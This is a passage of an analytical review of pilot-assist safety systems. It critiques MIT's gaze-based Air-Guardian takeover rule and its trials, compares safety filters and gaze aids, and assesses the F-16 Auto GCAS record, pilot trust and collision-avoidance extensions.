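If the threshold is 40 pixels, a pilot looking at (140, 45), about 8 pixels from the centre, keeps control. If the pilot glances at (60, 95), about 98 pixels from the centre, the guardian takes over.

Yin and colleagues' formula for this rule gives the guardian control when the distance is at or below the threshold, but they write several times in the text that it intervenes when the distance is above the threshold. The formula must be a misprint, because a guardian that followed it would take over from attentive pilots and hand control back when they looked away.

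Reducing the map to a single centre also discards a lot of information. If the map has two equally bright obstacles, at (40, 50) and (160, 50), the centre is at (100, 50), where there is nothing. A pilot looking straight at either obstacle is 60 pixels from the centre and loses control to the guardian, while a pilot looking at the empty middle keeps it.

Yin and colleagues chose the centre because the CfC network's map tends to highlight the goal, whereas an LSTM's map highlights many places. They accept that other networks would need a more elaborate comparison. But if the map mostly highlights the waypoint, the rule mostly checks whether the pilot is looking there. Yin and colleagues also report that the human pilots based their decisions mainly on surrounding constraints, such as the canyon. A pilot watching a canyon wall could therefore lose control to the guardian for not looking at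 the waypoint.

### Blending or switching commands

Once the rule has set I to 1 (intervene) or 0 (leave the pilot alone), an optimisation chooses the command. With u_p for the pilot's command and u_g for the guardian's, it minimises, over a short planning horizon, the sum of

q_p·‖u − u_p‖² + I·q_g·‖u − u_g‖²

subject to a model of the aircraft and a requirement to stay in a safe set. The weights q_p and q_g set how much authority each side has. Suppose the pilot is flying level, the guardian wants a 10-degree climb, and the weights are 1 and 4. When I = 0, the aircraft flies level. When I = 1, it climbs at 8 degrees, which is a blend.

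The paper prints the formula without the squares, although it calls the problem a quadratic program, which implies them. Without squares, the side with the larger weight determines the whole command, so the aircraft would climb at the full 10 degrees. In the simulator trial, the guardian likewise had full control whenever it was active. Air-Guardian as tested therefore overrides the pilot, although its mathematics also allows correction.

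Yin and colleagues tuned the threshold during the experiments to balance the pilot's control against overall performance. They suggest that studying what pilots look at when distracted might produce a better threshold. Until someone does that, the threshold would probably need retuning for each new aircraft or task.

### The simulator and drone trials

In the simulator, six people with no training in the task used a joystick to fly a fixed-wing aircraft through a canyon, for ten rounds with the guardian and ten without. Yin and colleagues explain that they used untrained people because the guardian, after its own limited training, was no better than a professional pilot.

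The second trial used a real four-rotor drone and a guardian trained on about 100 expert flights in a wood. Six people flew the drone to a red camping chair from four starting points, making eight flights alone and eight with the guardian.

| Measure | Pilot alone | With guardian | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator: collision rate | 46% | 23% | 0.0004 |
| Simulator: mean score | 0.31 | 0.49 | Not given |
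| Drone: mean maximum deviation from a straight path | 1.03 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| Drone: mean maximum speed | 1.56 | 1.10 | 0.0000016 |

(The paper gives no units for the drone's results, which are presumably metres and metres per second.)

Halving the collision rate is a large effect, but the paper's p-value overstates the evidence for it. With sixty rounds in each condition, there would be about 28 collisions without the guardian and 14 with it. If every round were independent, an ordinary test would give a p-value of about 0.01. The paper doesn't describe its test, but its smaller p-value may come from measuring collisions over a fixed flying distance.

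The rounds are not independent, however, because one person's ten rounds all depend on that person's skill, so the trial has a sample of six. A sign test, which counts only how many people improved, would give p = 0.03 if all six crashed less often with the guardian, and p = 0.22 if five did. Yin and colleagues don't report results for each person or the order in which people flew the rounds. Beginners improve quickly at a game, so practice could explain part of the difference if the rounds with the guardian tended to come later.

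The game was also hard for them. Each waypoint earned 0.5 points, so average scores of 0.31 and 0.49 mean they averaged fewer than one waypoint per round in both conditions. It is unclear how much a guardian that helps beginners would help a trained pilot.

A more basic problem is that the trial can't separate the effect of the takeover rule from the effect of the guardian's flying. The published results include no rounds that the guardian flew alone and none in which it took over at random moments. If the network flies this canyon better than a beginner, giving it control for part of each round should reduce collisions whatever triggers the takeover. The trial therefore supports the claim that sharing control with this network helps beginners, but gives little evidence that comparing attention is a good way to decide when to take over.

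The drone trial did not measure collisions. Lower speed and a straighter path plausibly reduce risk on a simple flight to a chair, but a straight line is the best path only when nothing is in the way. A guardian that had learned to fly slowly would also slow down any pilot it took over from, whether or not that pilot was attentive. The result for speed is much stronger than the result for deviation, which is borderline. The p-value for deviation appears to be one-sided, in which case the usual two-sided value would be about 0.10.

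The drone figures also probably provide no evidence about gaze. Yin and colleagues first tested the system using the attention map of a second network, trained to imitate one pilot, in place of the pilot's attention. They then tried real eye tracking in the field but put those flights in supplementary material, so the figures in the table seem to come from the substitute. That network bases its map on the camera image and cannot detect that the person flying is looking at a phone. If the figures do come from it, they show what happened when the guardian took over because two networks' attention maps differed.

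### A theorem that assumes a safe guardian

Yin and colleagues also offer a proof that their rule keeps the aircraft in a safe set. Its first assumption is that the safe set is forward invariant whenever the guardian is flying, meaning that an aircraft that starts in the set stays in it. The proof therefore assumes its conclusion for those periods. Forward invariance is the hardest thing to establish about a learned pilot, and the trials do not establish it.

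The part of the proof that covers periods when the pilot is flying is meant to show that similar attention maps imply similarly safe commands. It treats each map as the derivative of the command with respect to the image, meaning how much the command changes when the image changes. But two controllers can have identical derivatives and still give different commands. For example, if a pilot reacts to every change in the scene exactly as the guardian does but always holds the nose ten degrees lower, the derivatives match and the pilot still flies into the ground.

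VisualBackProp's map is not generally a derivative, because VisualBackProp multiplies activations, whereas a derivative depends on the network's weights. The point where a pilot is looking is not a derivative either. The takeover rule also compares only the centres of the maps, and very different maps can have the same centre.

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that safety "can not be fully guaranteed" if the guardian doesn't check the pilot's commands when the two attention maps agree. A pilot who looks at a ridge but misjudges it therefore gets no help. Yin and colleagues propose adding safety constraints to the optimisation, with a network to estimate the necessary quantities from the camera image. That would bring back the problem of Xiao and colleagues' camera-driven car, which crashed mostly because of errors in such estimates.

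Yin and colleagues don't intend Air-Guardian to replace other safety systems, and using it alongside them seems right. It could warn early when the pilot's gaze drifts, while a separate filter checks every command, whether or not the pilot seems attentive. The published results don't measure how much earlier such a warning would come.

### Does gaze show attention?

Using gaze this way depends on the eye–mind hypothesis that people look at what they are currently processing. Most eye-tracking studies rely on this hypothesis, according to *Visual scanning strategies in the cockpit are modulated by pilots’ expertise*, which compared professional pilots with non-pilots in a simulator.

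People can also look straight at something and fail to notice it, which is called inattentional blindness. In *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS*, De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard (2025) measured this with 24 drivers in a real car. The drivers read text messages on a head-up display, which projects information into their view of the road. At the same time, they had to report the brake light of the car in front, a child-sized mannequin, or a small target by the road.

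Drivers missed or reported late 60 of 576 events, and the eye tracker had usable data for 55 of those 60. In 33 cases, the driver looked directly at the object but never reported it. In another 17, the driver looked at it but responded late. In the remaining five, the driver did not look at it. A guardian that checked only whether the driver had looked at the right object would have missed 50 of the 55 failures.

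That proportion is probably higher than it would be without the display. Most of the missed objects were brake lights, and the text appeared over the same part of the scene, so a driver reading a message would have seemed to be looking at the car in front. No driver completely missed the child. Fighter pilots also use head-up displays, and gaze direction alone does not show whether a pilot is reading the symbols or looking at the ridge behind them. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard describe an early NASA experiment in which two of eight pilots never noticed an aircraft taxiing onto the runway ahead of them.

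The opposite error also occurs. Pilots can notice a change in airspeed without looking at the speed display, because they see it move at the edge of their vision. A guardian would count this as inattention and might take over from a pilot who was well aware of the situation.

Fu, Peña and colleagues (2026), in *From Gaze Allocation to Scan Sequences*, tracked the gaze of 36 pilots during simulated instrument landings with low cloud and poor visibility. On successful approaches, pilots looked outside less, kept their gaze within a smaller area, and returned to the instruments in a more organised pattern. Success therefore depended on the order in which pilots looked at things as well as where they looked, and the best pattern changed between stages of the approach.

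Air-Guardian's rule compares one gaze point with one centre and ignores the order of the pilot's glances, so a pilot properly checking the instruments could trigger a takeover with each glance away from the centre. Averaging the gaze over several seconds would reduce these unnecessary takeovers, but it would also delay justified ones. At 450 knots, an aircraft travels about 700 metres during a three-second averaging period.

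Eye trackers can fail too. Fu and colleagues discarded nine recordings that were incomplete or had lost the gaze or simulator signal, even though their participants sat still in an office with steady lighting. Eye tracking would be harder in an aircraft that shakes and turns in bright sunlight. A guardian needs a rule for missing gaze data, because it could take control from an alert pilot if it treats a lost signal as inattention, or leave an unconscious pilot flying if it treats the loss as attention.

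### Do attention maps show a network's reasons?

Yin and colleagues argue that attention maps make takeovers easy to interpret, because a pilot can see what the guardian was focusing on. This is true only if the map is faithful, meaning it marks the parts of the image that influence the output and no others.

Inspecting a map by eye can't establish this. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, reviews tests of attention-mapping methods. In some tests, the methods were insensitive to the network's learned parameters, so their maps could not have been explaining what the network had learned. In another, researchers removed the features that a map marked as important and retrained the network. Several methods did little better than choosing features at random, although later work found that the way researchers blank out parts of an image can distort such tests.

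A map's faithfulness can also depend on the task. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) examined networks that detect fake speech. Under one type of attack, the parts of the input that received more attention also tended to matter more to the decision, with a correlation of +0.62. Under another, the correlation was −0.28 and not statistically significant. The maps were equally stable in both cases, so stability did not indicate faithfulness.

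These studies concern other methods and data, so they don't show that VisualBackProp's maps are wrong, but they indicate what kind of evidence is missing. Yin and colleagues present examples in which the CfC network's map highlights the waypoint more clearly than the LSTM's does. A better test would remove the waypoint from the image and check whether the guardian's command changes, then do the same with an area that the map leaves dark. The misleading LSTM maps in Chahine and colleagues' drone flights are already a reason for caution.

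An unfaithful map could still be a useful trigger if its centre happened to fall where the pilot should be looking. But the pilot would then get a false explanation of the takeover, and there would be little reason to expect the trigger to work in unfamiliar terrain.

### Gaze-based help that leaves the operator in control

Other researchers have avoided some of these problems by using measurements of the operator to give advice. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) tested an aid for a commander who supervises three simulated drones protecting a convoy. An eye tracker followed the commander's gaze on the main map display. If the commander did not look at the relevant area within three seconds of an important event, such as the loss of a drone, the system showed a message, a change of colour or a flashing box. It left all decisions to the commander.

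The simulation already records each event and where it appears on the screen, so this system doesn't need an attention map and only has to check whether the commander has looked there. If the commander looks at an event without noticing it, the system fails to show a cue.

Twenty-five students, most of them in military training programmes, each completed one mission with the aid and one without. Their scores were based on the convoy's condition, the time taken and the number of late strikes reported. Overall, they scored better with the aid (p = 0.013), but the improvement appeared only among those who did the unaided mission first. Those who started with the aid scored about the same in both missions (p = 0.77).

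Jei and colleagues suggest that learning explains this. If the aid and one mission's practice each add about ten points, people who start without the aid improve by about twenty points in their second mission. For those who start with it, losing the aid cancels the benefit of practice. The results therefore don't show whether the aid helps everyone or only people who already know the task. Air-Guardian's simulator trial has the same problem, because Yin and colleagues don't give the order of the rounds.

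When asked afterwards, 88% of the participants said they had not noticed the cues. Jei and colleagues take this as a sign that the aid was unobtrusive and suggest that the cues may have influenced decisions without being noticed. It could also mean that the cues had less effect than the scores suggest. The aid did not significantly change how quickly commanders made their first decision after an interruption.

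*AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured workload instead of gaze, using a headset that tracks blood flow in the brain with near-infrared light. Eight licensed pilots worked through a preflight checklist in virtual reality. A language model cut the guidance to the essentials when the headset indicated overload and added detail when it indicated underload. The pilots spent more time at a suitable level of workload for memory and perception, and finished sooner.

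Wen and colleagues tested only eight pilots, too few to settle much, and their task, a preflight checklist, is very different from low flying. But they included a condition with random guidance to check whether responding to the pilot's state mattered. A similar condition in Air-Guardian's simulator trial, with takeovers at random moments, would have tested the attention rule itself.

### Filters that preserve the sense of control

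A safe override can still make people dislike the system or switch it off. The best evidence on how to avoid this comes from motor racing. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard et al., 2025), a project by Princeton University and Toyota Research Institute, tested two safety filters on 83 people in a realistic driving simulator.

Both filters use a network trained by trial and error to estimate V, the smallest distance the car will have from the edge of the track or another car if it drives as safely as possible from now on. The network also estimates Q, the same distance if the car first carries out a particular command. The last-resort filter does nothing until V reaches zero, then takes over completely. The human-centred filter makes the smallest change to the driver's command that satisfies

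Q ≥ 0.7V

If V is 10 metres, a command that leaves 8 metres passes unchanged, but the filter replaces a command that would leave only 3 with the closest one that leaves 7. This is a barrier condition, but it doesn't require equations for the car's motion. In practice, the filter searches only mixtures of the driver's command and the backup's, because the network's estimates contain errors that made the car less safe when the filter searched more widely.

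Each person drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes under their group's condition, and another five minutes without help. One group had the human-centred filter, one had the last-resort filter and one had no filter, and everyone was told that they might receive assistance. This design controlled for practice and for the effect of expecting help, neither of which Air-Guardian's reported trials appear to have controlled for.

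| | Human-centred filter | Last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving time with an intervention | 30.3% | 19.7% |
| Average change to the driver's command | 0.184 | 0.305 |

(Steering, throttle and brake each run from −1 to 1.)

The human-centred filter intervened more often than the last-resort filter but changed the driver's commands less. Drivers who used it felt more in control than those with the last-resort filter, and their sense of control did not differ significantly from that of unassisted drivers. They also had far fewer failures than unassisted drivers. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety, and neither significantly reduced collisions with the other car. The sense of control therefore seems to depend more on how much a filter changes the driver's command than on how often it does so.

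Research on robot arms is consistent with this. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026), people operating an arm remotely rated a barrier-based method higher for control and safety than other forms of shared control. They felt less in control when the assistance differed from what they intended.

This raises a concern about Air-Guardian. In the simulator, it took over completely, as the last-resort filter does, and could do so even when the pilot's command was safe. Its published trials include no ratings of how in control the pilots felt. According to MIT News' *AI copilot enhances human precision for safer aviation*, feedback suggested that an indicator, such as a bar, might make it clearer when the guardian has control. Drivers in the study by Oh and colleagues saw arrows showing the direction and size of each correction.

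In the final session, with the filters off, average lap times got worse in both groups that had used a filter, while the unassisted group kept improving. The differences were not statistically significant, but drivers may have started to rely on the filters. A military pilot may have to fly when the guardian is broken or switched off, so a longer trial should also measure unassisted skill.

### When the assistance is at fault

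All of these designs focus mostly on human error. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, 2026) considers faulty assistance, using a simulated F-16 whose pilot is trying to follow a changing pitch angle. It starts with a system that limits its help according to the pilot's workload, calculated as the square of the pilot's command plus the square of the command's rate of change.

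Suppose a fault makes the automation push the nose down. The pilot pulls back harder, which raises the measured workload. If the system sets its limits from recent workload, the fault also shifts those limits, so the faulty command remains acceptable.

Uzun and Yildiz prevent this by running a second model of the pilot and aircraft with no assistance. They set the workload limits from that model and keep the real aircraft close to the model's path. Switching the assistance off always satisfies their conditions, so the filter always has a permitted option. In simulations of four kinds of severe fault, the limits did not drift. The method assumes that a well-trained pilot can fly the aircraft safely alone, which is false if the pilot has passed out. Yin and colleagues' theorem instead assumes that the guardian can fly it safely alone.

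Air-Guardian has a similar weakness. Once it takes over, its flying determines what appears in the image, and its map determines where the pilot should be looking. If it mistakes a shadow for the way out of the canyon and turns towards a wall, a pilot who stares at the wall is looking far from the map's centre, so the rule leaves the guardian in control. The pilot could regain control by looking at the shadow, but has no reason to. A guardian of this kind therefore needs an override that doesn't depend on where the pilot is looking, such as a switch on the stick.

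## What has automatic ground collision avoidance achieved in service?

US F-16s have carried Auto GCAS since 2014, which makes it the clearest example of a guardian in regular military use. It monitors only the aircraft and the ground, not the pilot's attention, and the pilot can end a recovery at any time.

The system is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often after passing out or becoming disoriented. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

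### Predicting the pull-up

Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. In flight, GPS and inertial navigation, which tracks movement with onboard sensors, locate the aircraft on that map. The software scans the terrain ahead and reduces it to a profile of the highest points. It also continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment. As Thuloweit explains in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the recovery starts as soon as this path touches the profile. The autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the ground. In the terms used earlier, the system is a Simplex filter that simulates its backup manoeuvre in flight.

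The F-16 had six warning systems before it had automatic ground collision avoidance. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at AFRL, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that those systems had not changed the accident rate per flight hour. An unconscious pilot could not respond to a warning, and pilots who received warnings too early learned to ignore them or switched the systems off.

Burns's team based Auto GCAS on time instead of height. Suppose an F-16 flying at 450 knots over flat ground has an alarm set at 1,000 feet. In a 5-degree dive, the alarm sounds about 15 seconds before impact, when the pilot may be doing nothing unusual. In a 60-degree dive, pulling out at 5 g takes about 2,100 feet, so the alarm sounds too late to prevent a crash. The F-22 programme still chose a simpler version that keeps the automatic recovery but triggers it at a preset altitude.

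### Why preventing collisions comes third

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists three requirements for automatic ground collision avoidance, in order of priority. The first is to do no harm, so the system must not cause a loss of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger. The second is not to interfere with low flying, ground attack, air combat or close formation. The third is to prevent collisions.

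Together, these requirements set when the pull-up begins. The first limits how hard the system can pull, which determines how much height it needs to recover. The second prevents the system from starting while a pilot would still consider the intervention a nuisance. The third requires it to start while it can still clear the ground.

To find out when an intervention stops being a nuisance, the developers asked pilots to fly toward terrain in various conditions and pull up when they reached their comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than intended. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) call the time between the comfort limit and the last possible recovery the "nuisance budget".

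According to Burns, pilots did not want to get within about 1.5 seconds of the ground. Her team set the system to act with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of reaction time left, which is too little for a pilot to recover unaided but enough for a computer. In the 60-degree dive, the aircraft loses about 160 feet in a quarter of a second, so an error that large in the terrain map or position estimate could use up the margin.

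A system that made preventing collisions its top priority would intervene earlier, but it might save fewer people because annoyed pilots could switch it off. Suppose it could prevent 99% of ground collisions when on, but pilots switched it off for one flight in ten. If the danger were the same on every flight, it would prevent about 89% of collisions, fewer than a version that prevented 98% and stayed on.

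To make the system less surprising, its designers added two head-up display chevrons that move toward each other as a recovery approaches. A disoriented pilot can also start a recovery with a separate function, the Pilot Activated Recovery System (DefenceTalk, *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology*, 2012).

### The rescue of May 2016

On May 5, 2016, a student pilot from an allied country was practising air combat over Arizona when he passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 was flying at over 400 knots, above 17,000 feet. The turn became a dive, and in less than ten seconds the jet fell below 8,000 feet.

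According to Hobbs and colleagues, the student's instructor, Maj. Luke O'Sullivan, radioed "two recover" three times, as the jet descended past 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. A recorded voice in the cockpit called "altitude" just above 11,000 feet and "pull up" at around 8,000. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third radio call, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

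The student, whose call sign is Ocho, later told test pilots and engineers at Edwards Air Force Base that he woke to hear O'Sullivan saying "recover", saw the ground coming up and immediately pulled. By then the system had activated, and his pull added to the recovery. O'Sullivan did not know at first whether the student or the software had saved the jet. They worked it out from the recording of the head-up display.

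### From flight tests to the fleet

According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, engineers had a working system in the mid-1980s, but data storage was then too limited for operational aircraft. Shapiro reports that a later version was fully functional in the early 1990s, but the programme stopped because of an analysis of accident data. In 2003 Col. Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis counted crashes without the flying hours needed to calculate crash rates. After adding the hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who reacted too slowly or were incapacitated.

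The main AFRL and NASA flight tests ended in 2010. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, or one every five minutes. Shapiro gives 1,670 recoveries over 103 flights, with no failures. If the recoveries were independent, the true failure rate would be below about 0.2% with 95% confidence. This is strong evidence that the manoeuvre works under test conditions, but weaker evidence that it works in situations test crews had less reason to fly, such as a night flight with a faulty navigation unit.

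The Air Force began fitting the system to its later F-16s (Blocks 40 and 50) in September 2014. Two F-16 pilots died in ground collisions in the last two months of that year, before their aircraft had been upgraded. More than 600 F-16s had the system by 2016. Older F-16s had analogue flight computers with no software to modify, so engineers had to add digital processor cards first.

The F-35 received Auto GCAS in July 2019, after the F-16 and seven years ahead of plan, according to Lockheed Martin's *Life Saving Anti-Collision Software Integrated Into First F-35s* (2019). Before that, Tucker Hamilton, who later became the AI Accelerator's Air Force director, led the F-35 test force. In AFRL's *F-35s begin Auto GCAS test flights*, he says the testers' first objective was to do no harm, which also ranked first for the F-16.

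Some air forces, including Taiwan's, are still waiting for Auto GCAS. After Taiwan lost an F-16V at sea in January 2026, its air force wrote to a senior US general to ask for faster work on the system. According to *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper *Liberty Times* (自由時報), the upgrade has slipped from 2026 to 2028 because the jets also need new flight computers. Taiwan and the United States began testing the software after its release in July.

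### Twelve aircraft and thirteen pilots

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, the highest published count. AFRL has published lower figures, but the counts are consistent if they come from different dates.

| Source | Date of count | Aircraft saved | Pilots saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapiro | 2016 | 4 | 4 |
| Wetsig | After the July 2020 save | 10 | 11 |
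| AFRL | Undated | 11 | 12 |
| Lockheed Martin | Undated | 12 | 13 |

The ten aircraft come from Wetsig, in *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, and the eleven from AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Lockheed Martin's text describes the F-35 upgrade as due to start in June 2019, yet its count is higher than the one AFRL gave at least a year later. The company presumably updated the count without revising the rest. The total may have risen since. The extra pilot probably comes from a two-seat F-16, since one save involved a student and an instructor together.

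In 2012, engineers forecast that the system would save 14 aircraft, 10 people and $530 million over the F-16's remaining life. It has already saved more than 10 pilots and close to 14 aircraft.

The forecast and the official count of pilots saved measure different things. Between 1992 and 2004, the US Air Force had 34 F-16 ground collisions, which killed 24 people. That is about 0.7 deaths per crash, the same ratio as in the forecast of 10 lives saved for 14 aircraft. The official count treats everyone aboard a rescued aircraft as a life saved. At the historical ratio, 12 crashes would have killed eight or nine people. This is still an impressive result, but it does not yet exceed the forecast.

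### What counts as a save

Calling an activation a save means judging that the system started the recovery and that the aircraft would otherwise have hit the ground. A recording is usually enough to settle the first point. The late activation supports the second, because by then a pilot has almost no time left to react.

Ocho was unconscious, so his case is about as certain as a save can be. In the first save, in November 2014, the pilot was making a steep strafing attack, firing the aircraft's gun at a ground target. That pilot was awake and also pulled up, reaching 7 g and levelling out about 1,300 feet higher than the automatic recovery alone would have. It is harder to know what that pilot would have done a moment later without the system.

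Most activations are not saves. By the third year of a study of F-16 pilots, about a third had experienced an activation, but the official count of saves was still ten aircraft in 2020. The other activations must include nuisance activations and cases where the pilot would probably have recovered anyway. Reviewers have to judge which activations count as saves.

### Does it prevent 98% of ground collisions?

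AFRL says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 ground collisions, but Lyons and colleagues describe 98% as the share of past accidents that the designers aimed to prevent. The figure is therefore a design target, and the saves are not enough to confirm it.

Suppose the system has faced 12 potential crashes and prevented them all. At 95% confidence, its true success rate could still be as low as 78%. Engineers would need about 150 successes in a row to support a rate of at least 98%. If the system then failed to prevent a 13th crash, its observed rate would fall to 12 out of 13, or 92%.

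The count also has no comparison group. To know how many crashes the system prevents, analysts would need to compare the rate of ground collisions per flight hour in aircraft with and without it. Mapes made the same point about the old accident data, and Burns used the same measure to show that the earlier warnings had failed.

Older F-16s received Auto GCAS years after newer ones, so they could provide a rough comparison. The comparison would need adjusting because the Air National Guard and Air Force Reserve fly many of the older jets, and their pilots and missions may differ. Comparing the same squadrons before and after the upgrade would avoid some of this problem, but training and flying conditions also change over time.

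A comparison would also show whether the system changes how people fly. If pilots took more risks because they expected the system to save them, the number of saves would rise even if the system didn't reduce deaths. Lyons and colleagues raise this concern about the chevrons, which show a pilot how much room is left before the system acts.

AFRL's Kevin Price, a retired F-16 pilot, said the system had "essentially solved" ground collisions for the US Air Force's Block 40 and 50 F-16s. If almost none of those aircraft have hit the ground since the upgrade, that is better evidence than the saves, because it can be compared with the average of about 2.6 such crashes a year across the whole F-16 fleet before the upgrade. The crash rate would still need adjusting for how many of these jets fly and for how long.

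### Crashes outside its reach

Auto GCAS can only help if the aircraft has the system, the pilot has left it on, its position data are good and the jet can still climb. In December 2025, an F-16 from the Air Force's display team crashed in California after engine damage left it without enough thrust to stay airborne, as Satam (2026) reports in *Turned Compressor Vanes Led to Loss of Thrust in Thunderbird F-16 Crash*. The pilot ejected. A pull-up can only delay a crash in that condition, because the climb uses up speed that the engine cannot restore.

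Loss of position data is more troubling because it can also disorient the pilot. In December 2020, Capt. Durwood Jones died when his F-16C crashed in Michigan on a night training flight. According to Air Combat Command's *ACC releases Accident Investigation Board Report for F-16 Crash in the Hiawatha*, his GPS had degraded shortly after take-off, and he tried to realign the navigation system in flight. The U.S. Air Force Accident Investigation Board (2021) blamed the crash on his failure to recover from spatial disorientation during a dive that may have reached 90 degrees nose-down and 600 knots.

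This crash would count as a failure of Auto GCAS only if the jet had the system and it was switched on. Even then, the software could not reliably compare the aircraft's path with the terrain without the aircraft's position. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* describes another F-16 that crashed after its combined GPS and inertial navigation unit and a backup attitude indicator failed. A guardian that uses the same navigation data as the pilot's displays may therefore fail just when the pilot needs it, and an enemy can try to cause the same failure by jamming.

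### How F-16 pilots came to trust it

Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, so its protection depends on whether they accept it. Lyons and colleagues first interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards. The most important reason they trusted the system was that it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability, the chevrons and a recovery like the one they had learned in training. But these test pilots had extensive experience of the system, so pilots in ordinary squadrons might well have reacted differently.

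A larger study from 2015 to 2018 covered about 500 operational F-16 pilots. The table shows its results, as summarised by Lyons (2021) in *Trust Research in AFRL*. The activation column appears to give the share of pilots who had experienced an activation.

| Year of study | Surveyed | Interviewed | Trust | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
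| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, and early errors made them unsure of it. Some units flew with it off, and some pilots turned it off for formation flights. NASA's Mark Skoog, who worked on the system, gives a conflicting account in AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, describing a "complete reversal in pilot opinion" within weeks of its introduction. The field study is better evidence because it is based on responses from pilots across the force.

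Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) analysed the first-year interviews in more detail in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. Pilots generally trusted the system to an appropriate degree and kept a healthy scepticism. They tended to blame its faults on hardware, which helped protect their trust in the design. They also reported that an activation did not damage a pilot's reputation. Pilots who feared embarrassment would have a reason to switch the system off or keep quiet about a rescue.

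Saves greatly increased pilots' trust in the system. Lyons calls the rescue of a student, captured on video, the "tipping point" in the second year, and a later save of a student and instructor together strengthened trust further. Seeing the aircraft recover probably persuaded pilots more than a reliability figure would have.

In the second year, pilots were increasingly worried about a new kind of nuisance activation, even as their overall trust in the system rose. By the third year, they understood the problem, could predict it and knew that a fix was coming. This suggests that pilots may tolerate some false alarms from a system that has saved their colleagues, provided they know when to expect them. Lyons gives no rate of nuisance activations, so we can't tell from this how many they would tolerate.

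The study cannot isolate the effect of the saves either. Over the same period, training improved, pilots gained experience with the manually triggered recovery, and engineers used the researchers' findings to improve the system. The survey sample also shrank by almost half, and sceptical pilots may have been less likely to answer the later rounds.

High trust also brings a risk. By the third year, pilots were using the chevrons in strafing training and operations, although the designers had meant them to warn of a recovery. Using them this way may help pilots judge a safe attack but could also encourage them to fly closer to the limit. The trust scores do not separate these effects.

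### Avoiding other aircraft

The Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System (Auto ACAS) applies the same idea to mid-air collisions, which account for about 24% of F-16 losses. Always pulling up could lift one aircraft into another, so the system chooses from nine manoeuvres. Seven combine a roll with a pull, one pushes the nose down, and one locks the controls to hold course until the danger has passed.

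The aircraft continuously exchange possible escape manoeuvres over a data link and select a combination that keeps them apart. Like Auto GCAS, the system acts at the last moment so that pilots can still practise close combat. According to Price, two fighters can manoeuvre aggressively within 500 feet of each other without triggering the system unless they are going to collide.

The Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System (Auto ICAS) combines protection against hitting the ground (Auto GCAS) and other aircraft (Auto ACAS). It must ensure that a maneuver to avoid one doesn't cause a collision with the other. AFRL completed successful flight tests on the F-16 in 2017, but the data link used in the tests was unsuitable for regular service, which requires encryption and a high data rate.

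Price puts the minimum at 20 position updates a second and the ideal at 40. Two jets flying head-on, each at 450 knots, get about 23 metres closer between updates at the lower rate. With one update a second, they would get about 460 metres closer, roughly three times the separation Price describes.

Auto GCAS is in regular service, but Auto ICAS is not. A related system for the F-35, called Collision Avoidance Manual Deconfliction, was being tested at Edwards in July 2025, with the UK and AFRL each paying half the cost, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. and UK Are Developing Collision Avoidance Tech for the F-35* (2025). It is meant to prevent collisions with civilian as well as military aircraft. Auto ACAS cannot prevent collisions between military and civilian aircraft because it requires both aircraft to have compatible data links, and military and civilian aircraft have none in common.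 Auto ACAS therefore could not have prevented an earlier collision between an F-16 and a civilian Cessna, which killed both people in the Cessna.

The F-35 programme had deferred the new system from its current upgrade, Block 4, and had set no date for introducing it. Price said the programme had come close to dropping the system completely, in which case his team would also have lost access to test aircraft.

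## How are AI-controlled aircraft and boats kept safe in tests?

Auto GCAS protects trained pilots in an aircraft that engineers have known for decades. A neural network that flies an aircraft has no service record and can only build one by flying. Test teams therefore use several safeguards and, where the aircraft has a cockpit, keep a human pilot on board.

### The layers around the network

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes such safeguards for a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a lead aircraft flown by a human. The wingman would stand in for an uncrewed jet but carry a safety pilot and a test engineer. It would be either the X-62 VISTA (the modified F-16 that later carried the Guardrails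 filter) or a Learjet, both of which can imitate other aircraft.

The network outputs a command for pitch, roll, yaw and speed. If necessary, a safety filter replaces it with the nearest command that keeps the wingman a minimum distance from the lead and inside a geofence. A switch called the control selector then passes either the resulting command or the safety pilot's to the aircraft.

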